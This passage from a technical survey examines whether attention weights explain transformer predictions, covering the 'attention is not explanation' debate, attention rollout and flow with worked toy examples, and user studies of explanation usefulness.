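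Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods. Madsen and colleagues agree, because the methods used as the standard may themselves be unfaithful. When agreement is low, the methods can't all accurately describe the same thing, but low agreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong or whether they describe different things.

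### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to its reader. One way to test usefulness is to see whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Yin and Neubig had 10 graduate students in machine learning make 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with contrastive gradient × input. It was 63.1% with ordinary ablation and 64.6% with contrastive ablation. The students called contrastive ablation useful 65% of the time, compared with 47% for ordinary ablation. Contrastive explanations therefore improved accuracy by only a few percentage points, and had a larger effect on how useful the students found the explanations.

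Sun's thesis collects six papers on highlighted tokens, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, several of which found a tension between faithfulness and plausibility. In a comparison of highlighting methods, pairs of related phrases did best on most measures, including agreement with human annotators, but single tokens did better on comprehensiveness. In work on written explanations of a model's uncertainty, the version that stayed closest to the highlighted evidence was more faithful, but people rated a looser version more helpful.

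The last of the six papers, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), tested how explanations affect people's decisions. In the study, 208 people judged the output of a fact-checking system. Each person saw eight claims with the system's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents they could open. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, a second got an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third got only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. The system was right half the time. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research.

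| Outcome | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Rated usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People liked the explanations, but the type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on whether they used the verdict. They reported relying on the evidence in 68% of decisions and on the explanation in 52%. They rated explanations higher when the system was right (5.30 on average) than when it was wrong (4.56), so the ratings partly reflected whether the verdict was correct.

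Easy access to the evidence may have hidden some of the explanations' effect, since people without an explanation made up for it by reading more. The study also used written explanations, some of which the researchers edited. It measured whether people accepted a verdict, not whether they understood how the model reached it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking experiments in which highlighted words did little to help people judge claims and sometimes led them to accept wrong advice.

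## Reading the attention weights of a single layer

Reading attention weights takes less computation than any other way of explaining a per-token prediction. The user runs the model once, without ablations or gradients, chooses a layer and reads off the attention row of the target position, which gives one number for every token in the text. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether a heat map of these numbers explains anything. Some of the problems are easy to see from how the numbers are computed.

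### From several heads to one list

A layer has several heads, each with its own row of attention weights, so the user has to combine the rows or pick one. The table shows invented rows for "Jordan" in a layer with two heads.

| Row for "Jordan" | Jordan | scored | twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

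The average ranks "scored" first, while the maximum ranks "twice" first. Averaging keeps the total at 1, but in BERT-base the other eleven heads can obscure one important head. The maximum preserves a strong weight from any head, but a single irrelevant head can then rank a token first, and the scores no longer add up to 1.

Picking one head avoids both problems, but the choice needs a reason. BERT-base has 144 heads. If each put its largest weight on one of the three words at random, about 48 would favour "scored", so anyone looking for a head that supports the expected explanation will find one. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) report in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* that early experiments on BERT-like models gave "little hope" of finding a single layer or head with even plausible explanations, and they ran their main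 experiments on older recurrent networks instead.

Some heads have a recognisable function that may have little to do with the prediction. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split the first-layer attention scores of GPT-2 into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. In one head, the token part is large for pairs that belong together, such as "sap" and "iens" or "Michael" and "Jackson". The position parts favour nearby tokens whatever the words are. A large weight from "Jackson" to "Michael" may therefore mean only that the two words are neighbours and often form a name.

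All three ways of combining heads also lose the sign of a contribution. Lopardo and colleagues show this for a one-layer classifier with $H$ heads, whose output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_j a_j^{(h)}\,\left(w^{(h)}\cdot v_j^{(h)}\right),$$

where $w^{(h)}$ contains the output layer's weights for head $h$. The attention weight $a_j$ is always positive, but $w\cdot v_j$ can be positive, negative or zero. If it is zero, token $j$ adds nothing to the output, however large its attention weight. In the toy example, suppose that $w\cdot v_j$ is 2 for "scored" in head A and −1 for "twice" in head B, with person minus place as the target score. Before the division by $H$, the two contributions are $+1.2$ and $-0.64$. A heat map of the maximum weights shows both words in nearly the same colour, although one supports "person" and the other "place".

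### Weight on a position and weight on its word

Although the last layer's output goes straight to the label, its attention weights are hard to assign to individual words because each position already holds a mixture of words. Suppose the vector at "twice" consists of 20% "Jordan", 50% "scored" and 30% "twice" just before the last layer. Of the average weight of 0.37 on that position, only about 0.11 belongs to the word "twice", and 0.19 belongs to "scored". Attention rollout, covered in the next section, is meant to do this calculation for all layers.

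How much this matters depends on how well a hidden vector still represents its own word. Brunner and colleagues call a hidden vector identifiable if a function can map it to a point whose nearest neighbour among the text's input embeddings is the correct token. In BERT-base, the vectors stay close to their own embeddings without any mapping until about the fourth layer, then drift away. The linear map described earlier still recovers 93% of the tokens after the last layer, but the way the model encodes a word's identity changes with depth. A map trained on the first layer recovers fewer than 70% of tokens in the last two layers, while one trained on the last layer works as well or better on most earlier layers.

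A token can be recovered from its vector even when other tokens contribute most of that vector, because recovery only requires enough information to tell the token apart from a few dozen others in the text. By the gradient measure described earlier, every token is the largest contributor to its own vector in the first three layers. By the sixth layer, another token is the largest contributor at 18% of positions, and this rises to 30% in the last two layers.

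It is therefore reasonable to label a column of the heat map "twice", but not to treat all the weight in that column as evidence from "twice". Brunner and colleagues found that most of the mixing is local and that the nearest neighbours contribute most at every depth. Some blur between adjacent words may do little harm in a document classifier, but it is more serious in a tagger, because the words that distinguish a person from a place are often right next to the name.

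The last layer's weights can also miss evidence completely. If the third layer added the information that a verb follows "Jordan" to the vector at "Jordan", the residual connection may carry it to the last layer without further attention to "scored". The weight on "scored" in the last layer can then be near zero even though the label depends on that word. Reading the first layer avoids the mixtures, since every vector still represents one word, but nine or more layers of processing separate those weights from the label.

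### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that in long texts, many different attention rows give the same head output. Stack the vectors $v_jW_O$ as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that a head's output at one position is $aT$, where $a$ is the attention row. In a text of $n$ tokens, $T$ has $n$ rows, but its rank is at most the number of entries in a value vector, which is 64 in BERT-base. If $n$ is larger than that number, there are nonzero vectors $z$ with $zT=0$. Adding such a vector to $a$ changes the weights but not the output.

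The new weights must also be a valid attention row. They sum to 1 if the entries of $z$ sum to 0, which removes one more dimension, leaving at least $n-65$. They stay positive if $z is small enough, because the softmax makes every original weight positive. So once a text has more than 65 tokens, each row has infinitely many alternatives that lead to the same prediction.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, a head could have single-number values of 1, 2 and 3 at "Jordan", "scored" and "twice". The attention rows (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would then both give an output of 1.8, but the first suggests that "scored" is twice as important as "Jordan", and the second that they are equally important.

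As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes the part of the row that has no effect on the output:

$$a^{\perp}=a-\text{Proj}_{\{z:\,zT=0\}}(a).$$

On Wikipedia text, raw and effective attention are identical up to 64 tokens, and their correlation then falls as the text gets longer. This difference therefore hardly affects taggers that process one short sentence at a time, but it does affect question answering, where inputs of 512 tokens are common.

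The entries of effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1. Effective attention is the smallest set of weights that would have produced the output, which may differ a lot from the weights that did produce it. In the tiny head it is about (0.13, 0.26, 0.39), so "twice" gets the largest weight, although the actual products of weight and value were 0.3, 1.2 and 0.3. Values with a single entry are an extreme case, but the example shows why the proof doesn't make raw weights meaningless. The model computed one particular row of weights from its queries and keys. The proof shows that nobody could recover that row from the head's output, and that very different heat maps could have given the same prediction.

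### Separators and the first token

Much of BERT's attention goes to tokens with no content. Besides CLS, BERT adds a separator, SEP, after each piece of text. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that CLS gets more attention in the early layers, SEP in the middle layers, and full stops and commas in the deep layers. After looking at gradients, they suggested that attention to SEP is generally a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing.

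Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even if the text contains nothing that the head responds to, so the weight has to go somewhere, and a token present in every text is a convenient place. Results with effective attention support this reading. When Brunner and colleagues repeated the analysis using effective attention, the peak at SEP and the sharp peak at punctuation between layers 10 and 12 disappeared, so both lay mostly in the part of the attention that doesn't affect the output. Methods that multiply each weight by the length of the vector it carries, covered in a later section, address the same problem more directly.

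In models that generate text, the first token often plays a similar role. Kamoda and colleagues traced its high score in GPT-2's first layer to the normalisation step, which divides each vector by a measure of its spread. The high score is unrelated to the first word's meaning. If GPT-2 reads "Jordan scored twice", a large weight on "Jordan" in a later row may reflect only its place at the start. A simple check is to add a neutral opening sentence. If the weight is due to the word itself, "Jordan" should still receive it in its new position.

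Deleting the special tokens and rescaling the remaining weights can create a new distortion. In an invented example, one head's row for "Jordan" is 0.04 on CLS, 0.03 on "Jordan", 0.06 on "scored", 0.03 on "twice" and 0.84 on SEP. Rescaling the three word weights gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which looks like clear evidence for "scored" even though the head put almost no weight on any word. A second, active head has weights of 0.02, 0.20, 0.10, 0.66 and 0.02 on the same tokens. If the user rescales each head before averaging the two, "scored" gets 0.30, compared with 0.15 if the user averages first and then rescales. Averaging first is better because inactive heads then have little influence, and the user should also report how much weight the special tokens had.

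### The dispute over attention as explanation

The experiments that started the dispute used simpler models than BERT. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running summary. The usual type, a BiLSTM, does this in both directions. A single attention layer then combines the resulting vectors into one vector for the output layer. These models produce only one row of attention weights per text, so there is no layer or head to choose.

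In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention has two properties they expected of a faithful explanation. The first was agreement with other measures of importance. They compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, on seven text classification datasets, four question answering datasets and SNLI, the inference dataset described earlier. For the BiLSTM, the average Kendall correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. For a model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The correlation was probably lower for the BiLSTM because its vector at each word can contain information from all the others.

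The second property was that different weights should give different predictions. Jain and Wallace froze the trained model, shuffled its attention weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output, which was often tiny. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the model put its largest weight on "waste", but they found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction.

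Jain and Wallace acknowledge weaknesses in both tests. Gradients are not a true standard, and a long tail of irrelevant words can lower a Kendall correlation. But gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than with attention, which noise alone wouldn't explain. There were also exceptions, such as when the model detected diabetes in a hospital record. A few telling words determined that prediction, and changing the attention weights did change it.

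*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision. They then removed weights in ranked order until the decision changed. Ranking by gradients with respect to the attention weights usually took fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking took fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

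They also varied the amount of mixing. Decisions flipped much sooner in models that mixed only neighbouring words than in recurrent ones, and sooner still in models with no mixing. In these last models, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. This suggests that attention's failures come largely from what happens before the attention layer, which matters for transformers because the last layer of BERT-base, for example, follows eleven layers of mixing.

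Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but rejecting the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and picked a separate row for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce those rows. A two-class classifier also reduces a whole review, 179 words on average, to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same number. In their view, attention provides an explanation, though not the only one.

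A fairer opponent, they argued, is a second model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. Its loss for each text is

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where the first term measures the difference between the predictions of the new model $a$ and the original $b$, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such models exist. On all four datasets they tested, one matched the original's performance with clearly different weights, although the differences were smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search.

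Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should improve the model's predictions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Model and source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (short reviews) | IMDb (long reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
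| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, opponent's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped more than any others on three datasets, and the opponent's weights were usually much worse. So the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on those words, which a faithful explanation has to establish. The second row is also a problem for both sides, because the BiLSTM loses less than 0.01 on SST with equal weights. The loss was just as small on two news datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them for that reason,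 arguing that attention is not an explanation if the model doesn't need it.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) thought the debate about attention had neglected its purpose, which for most participants was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Gradient, propagation and ablation methods were designed for that, and they normally follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. Gradients are also easy to compute, since they need only one backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova add that researchers sometimes judge attention by comparing it with gradients, and ask why they wouldn't use the gradients in the first place.

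This is a strong case against using raw attention by default, but it doesn't prove that the alternatives are faithful. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method. They grant that ablation creates unnatural inputs, that some gradient methods are unreliable, and that a list of scores per word is a very limited explanation. They also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. A heat map of such a model's attention would be misleading by design, which matters if the reader doesn't trust whoever trained the model.

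### Single texts, paired texts and generated text

Nearly all of this evidence concerns classifiers that read one text and give one label. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that attention matters least in such classifiers. In a recurrent single-text classifier, a word's weight depends only on its own vector and learned constants, apart from the rescaling that makes the weights sum to 1. They compare this to a gate that lets more or less of each word through. With paired texts, such as a question and a passage, the weight of a word in one text also depends on the other text. In translation, it depends on the words produced so far.

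They replaced the learned weights with equal or shuffled ones. The table gives some results for recurrent models. Scores are percentage accuracy, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Dataset and task | Original score | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
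| IMDb, film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| SNLI, inference | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN, question answering | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k, translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Part of this large contrast follows from how the models work. In the inference model, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of vectors from the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the answer only through the weights. Making the weights equal removes this influence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. The result shows that the weights are necessary, but not that the word with the largest weight is the most important one.

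A check by human annotators has the same limitation. They judged whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction, for 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. With the original weights, they found these words relevant in 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of examples from bAbI, a set of simple question answering tasks. After shuffling, the review classifier was still right 84% of the time, while the bAbI model was right 24% of the time.

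*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) offers some indirect support for the distinction. It describes an attempt to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary to question answering and natural language inference, where the method failed to produce different attention weights. Tasks with paired inputs may leave less room for alternative weights, or the training method may simply not have suited them.

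Self-attention, the kind used in transformers, counts as paired attention even when there is only one text, since the weight that "Jordan" gives to "scored" depends on both words. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, one layer after another, and performance dropped substantially on all three types of task. So the finding that attention hardly matters, which came from recurrent classifiers, doesn't carry over to per-token predictions in transformers, where other words can affect a token's label only through attention.

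The finding that attention ranks words poorly probably carries over to transformers. A model can rely on its attention weights even when they rank words poorly. On the CNN dataset, shuffling a recurrent model's weights lowered its score by 54.8 points, yet Jain and Wallace found a correlation of only 0.20 between attention and gradients for the same type of model on the same data. A transformer adds more layers of mixing, a residual connection that bypasses attention, and a choice among many heads, and each of these weakens the link between one row of weights and the label. None of these studies tested a tagger, so it's uncertain how large the problem is for entity labels. The row for "Jordan" can't replace ablation, though it may suggest which words to ablate first.

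### Learning from human highlights

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to combine the heads instead of choosing a fixed rule. For each token, ExpNet takes the attention weights from CLS to the token and from the token to CLS in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, 24 numbers in all. A hidden layer of 16 units turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The training data are texts with the words that justify the label marked. People marked the words in a hate speech dataset, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did most of the marking for film reviews (SST-2) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). People annotated all the test sets.

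Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third, measuring the overlap between its selected words and the human ones.

| F1 against human highlights | SST-2 | CoLA | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of the other established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

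ExpNet came first on every task, which suggests that some patterns in the attention heads can be used to identify words that people consider important, even on tasks it wasn't trained on. The comparison favours ExpNet in that the established methods had to select a fixed number of words per text, such as 15 for CoLA, whereas ExpNet could select as many as passed its threshold. This may partly explain why random selection beat all the established methods on CoLA. On a measure that uses only the ranking of the words, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and hate speech. ExpNet's result on CoLA also has a wide 95% interval, which reaches down to 0.389, barely above the score for random selection.

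These scores measure plausibility, because human highlights serve as the correct answers. If a classifier recognised hate speech from an irrelevant feature such as punctuation, ExpNet would still have learned to highlight the insults, and would score well for it. Mihaila defends this choice by arguing that faithfulness tests rely on unnatural inputs and have no correct answers to compare with. Those are real problems, but measuring agreement with people doesn't solve them. AT2, which learns its head weights from ablations, at least aims to identify what the model used.

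ExpNet also uses attention to and from CLS, so it explains one label for a whole text. A version for tagging could instead use attention to and from the target position, such as the weights from "Jordan" to each word and back. Annotators would need to mark the evidence for each label separately, and for many names they would mark mainly the name itself.

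## Tracing attention back through the earlier layers

By the last layer, each position holds a mixture of words, so a large weight on the position of "twice" may really be weight on "scored". The earlier layers' attention weights roughly record how the words were mixed, and can be used to trace the last layer's weights back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways of doing this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Both represent the model as a graph with a node for each position in each layer and an edge from each node down to every node it attends to. Attention rollout treats the weight on an edge as a proportion, while attention flow treats it as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. Both methods need only one run of the model and no gradients.

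### Attention rollout

The first step averages the $H$ heads in each layer $l$ into one matrix, $A^{(l)}$. The second allows for the residual connection by adding the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each position keeping its own content, and halving the total so that rows still sum to 1. The third step multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=0.5\,A^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)} .$$

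Row $i$ of $R$ is the explanation for position $i$. Each entry in the row is the sum of the weights of all paths from position $i$ down to one input word, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights on its edges.

Suppose the model has two layers and, for the toy sentence, the invented attention weights below, averaged over heads. These weights are separate from the numbers used earlier. Each row lists the weights on "Jordan", "scored" and "twice", in that order.

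| Attention row | Average over heads | After the residual step |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "Jordan" | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "scored" | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "twice" | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.05, 0.30, 0.65 |
| Layer 2, "Jordan" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |

Read alone, the last layer's row for "Jordan" favours "twice" over "scored" by three to one. But in layer 1 the position of "twice" took 0.6 of its attention from "scored". Rollout multiplies the layer 2 row by the three layer 1 rows:

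$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Jordan}&: 0.6(0.80)+0.1(0.10)+0.3(0.05)=0.480+0.010+0.015=0.505\\
\text{scored}&: 0.6(0.15)+0.1(0.85)+0.3(0.30)=0.090+0.085+0.090=0.265\\
\text{twice}&: 0.6(0.05)+0.1(0.05)+0.3(0.65)=0.030+0.005+0.195=0.230
\end{aligned}$$

So "scored" gets a slightly higher score than "twice". About a third of that score comes through the position of "twice", and another third was already in the vector at "Jordan" before the last layer ran.

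Abnar and Zuidema give the computation time as proportional to $d\,n^2$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. That is right for a single target, because only one row has to be multiplied down through the layers. Explaining all of a tagger's predictions requires multiplying whole matrices, which takes about $d\,n^3$ steps by the ordinary method and is still quick for a sentence.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph, including the residual step, but asks how much could pass from the target position to a given input word if no edge carries more than its weight and every node in between passes on exactly what it receives. This is the maximum flow problem, for which standard algorithms exist. A single path can carry no more than its narrowest edge. In a two-layer model the paths to one word never share an edge, so their limits simply add up:

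$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Jordan}&: \min(0.6,0.80)+\min(0.1,0.10)+\min(0.3,0.05)=0.60+0.10+0.05=0.75\\
\text{scored}&: \min(0.6,0.15)+\min(0.1,0.85)+\min(0.3,0.30)=0.15+0.10+0.30=0.55\\
\text{twice}&: \min(0.6,0.05)+\min(0.1,0.05)+\min(0.3,0.65)=0.05+0.05+0.30=0.40
\end{aligned}$$

The ranking is the same as rollout's. The scores add up to 1.70 instead of 1 because each word's score is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every edge available. With three or more layers, paths can merge. If two paths bring 0.3 and 0.2 to a node whose edge down to "scored" has a capacity of 0.4, only 0.4 gets through, and the algorithm has to account for that limit.

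Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give a bound of $d^2n^4$, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the bound by 16, compared with 4 for rollout. Flow is still practical for short texts. For a ten-word sentence, *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) reports 0.123 seconds for raw attention, 0.154 for rollout, 2.301 for its own version of flow and 2.701 for integrated gradients. Flow is much less practical for a passage of several hundred tokens, and a tagger would need a separate flow for every pair of target and input word.

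Researchers also disagree about whether flow values are Shapley values, which would give them attractive guarantees. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued that they are, if the tokens of one layer are the players and the total flow is the payoff they share. They also argued that raw attention and rollout can't be Shapley values. Their proof computes one flow for all the tokens together. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, objected that tokens can then compete for the same capacity elsewhere in the graph. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht objected that a joint maximum flow is usually not unique.

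The toy case supports the second objection. The edges leaving "Jordan" in layer 2 carry at most 1 in total, and that 1 can be divided among the three words as either (0.7, 0, 0.3) or (0.45, 0.55, 0). "Scored" gets no credit in the first split and most of the credit in the second.

Computing a separate flow for each word, as above, avoids the ambiguity. Metzger and colleagues do this and define the shared payoff as the sum of the separate flows. They acknowledge that this makes the Shapley property trivial. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead add a penalty term that selects a single joint flow. Both methods divide up attention, so none of the guarantees apply to the "person" logit.

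### Predicting the number of a verb

In Abnar and Zuidema's main experiment, a model reads a sentence up to its verb, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. Grammar suggests that "key" should decide the answer and that "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a small transformer with bidirectional attention, 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, and it was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the tokens by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and correlated this ranking with the rankings from attention. They also correlated the attention rankings with rankings from input gradients. The table gives the average rank correlations.

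| Method | Ablation, layer 1 | Ablation, layer 3 | Ablation, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with ablation far better than raw attention does. The correlations for raw attention also vary more from sentence to sentence (standard deviation 0.39, compared with 0.24 for rollout). This is good evidence that tracing attention back through the layers corrects some flaw in raw attention.

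But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout through all six (0.69 against 0.71). This may not hold in a deeper model, or on a task where the evidence takes several steps to reach the target. When gradients are the standard of comparison, rollout's lead over raw last-layer attention shrinks to 0.08.

The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 is surprising because only the residual step differs there. The model gave its answer from an added CLS token, and the weights come from that token's row. The residual step halves them all and adds 0.5 to the weight of CLS on itself. This can't change the order of the other words, so the drop presumably comes from CLS moving to the top of the list. The effect fades in higher layers.

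This matters for anyone using rollout on a tagger. A good explanation can mostly ignore the self-weight of CLS, which is a summary position with no word of its own. But the label for "Jordan" probably depends on the word itself, which rollout gave 0.505 in the toy case. As with the removal tests, it makes sense to rank the context words separately. The experiment doesn't test whether 0.505 is a fair estimate of the word's own contribution.

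In one sentence that the model classified correctly, the subject was "article" and the distracting noun was "systems". Rollout and flow both gave high weight to both nouns, and changing "article" to "articles" flipped the prediction. In a sentence that the model got wrong, both methods highlighted a plural noun near the start that was not the subject of the missing verb. Making that noun singular also flipped the prediction, so the prediction did depend on the highlighted word, which helps explain the mistake. Raw attention above the third layer was almost uniform in these examples.

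### Masked pronouns and sentiment

Abnar and Zuidema come closest to explaining a prediction at a particular word when they test BERT on two sentences with a masked pronoun, "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book" and "Mary convinced John of [mask] love". They compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" at the mask with the weights from the mask to the two people mentioned. In the first sentence, rollout and flow both matched the prediction, but raw attention in the last layer did not. In the second, only flow matched it.

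Two sentences can't establish much, and the criterion rests on a doubtful assumption that a model which predicts "her" must have drawn mostly on the name it treats as female. The model might instead have learned that one pronoun is more common before "book", or used one name to rule out the other. Replacing "Sara" with "Peter" and checking whether the prediction changed would have been a more direct test.

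The results for sentiment were weak. On 100 film review sentences, Abnar and Zuidema compared attention in a fine-tuned DistilBERT with input gradients. The correlations in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences. They describe all three as very low. Sentiment can depend on several words at once, and gradients are an uncertain guide to which words matter, so it's hard to know whether the attention measures or the gradients are at fault. The strong result on verb number didn't carry over to this model and task.

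### How much the residual weight matters

Giving the residual connection exactly half the weight in every layer is a convention, and the result can depend on it. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on attention, so that $\hat A=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A$. Repeating the toy calculation with other values gives:

| Weight on attention ($\lambda$) | Jordan | scored | twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.220 | 0.560 | 0.220 |
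| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.505 | 0.265 | 0.230 |
| 0.2 | 0.777 | 0.102 | 0.121 |

When the weight given to attention is below about 0.37, "twice" overtakes "scored". When attention has little weight, most of what reaches "Jordan" from other words arrives in a single step, and the single-step weights are larger for "twice" (0.6 in layer 2 plus 0.1 in layer 1) than for "scored" (0.2 plus 0.3). The two-step route through "twice", which was the reason for using rollout, contributes little.

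In BERT, probably less than half of an attention block's output comes from other positions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this share at 18.8% per block, whereas halving the raw attention weights, as rollout does, would put it at about 49%. The error builds up over 12 layers. If the heads spread their attention evenly over 58 tokens, rollout would attribute only 1.7% of a token's final vector to that token. Brunner and colleagues measured a median of 10.7% in texts averaging that length. The comparison is rough because BERT's heads don't spread their attention evenly, but it suggests that rollout overstates how thoroughly the words have mixed.

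In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) also criticise the equal weighting. The obvious remedy is to measure the weight in each layer, which the next section covers.

### Heads, feed-forward blocks and signs

Averaging the heads treats them as interchangeable. Suppose one head in layer 1 writes "a verb follows" into the vector at "Jordan", and a head in layer 2 reads only that part of the vector. The real path runs through those two heads, but the average mixes it with all the other paths. As a partial solution, Abnar and Zuidema suggest keeping the heads separate in the layer of interest and averaging them only in the layers below. Metzger and colleagues also trace single heads through the whole model. They found this useful in practice, but warn that a head can use the output of every head in the layer below, so head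 3 in one layer need not be related to head 3 in the next.

Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which can strengthen or erase parts of a vector. Leaving them out adds no false paths between positions, but if the block after layer 1 erased what "twice" had picked up from "scored", rollout would still credit "scored" with the 0.090 that came by that route.

The most serious gap for explaining a label is that rollout's scores have no sign and don't depend on the target. All the weights are positive, so a word that lowers the label's score gets credit just like one that raises it. The target score never enters the calculation. According to the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for models of health data, its rollout function accepts a target class and ignores it. The row (0.505, 0.265, 0.230) is therefore the same for "person", "place", and any other label the tagger might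 have put on "Jordan", so it can't be used to explain why the tagger chose one over another. Weighting the attention matrices by gradients before multiplying them makes the scores depend on the target, and a later section covers methods that do this.

Attention flow can be misleading, as an example from Metzger and colleagues shows. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer" a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji reduced that to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely label, at 0.59. Attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji little weight, which is nearly the opposite of what explains the positive label. When they computed the flow for each head separately, some heads sent all of it to the emoji, so averaging across heads had also hidden evidence of the emoji's effect.

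### Early tokens in text-generating models

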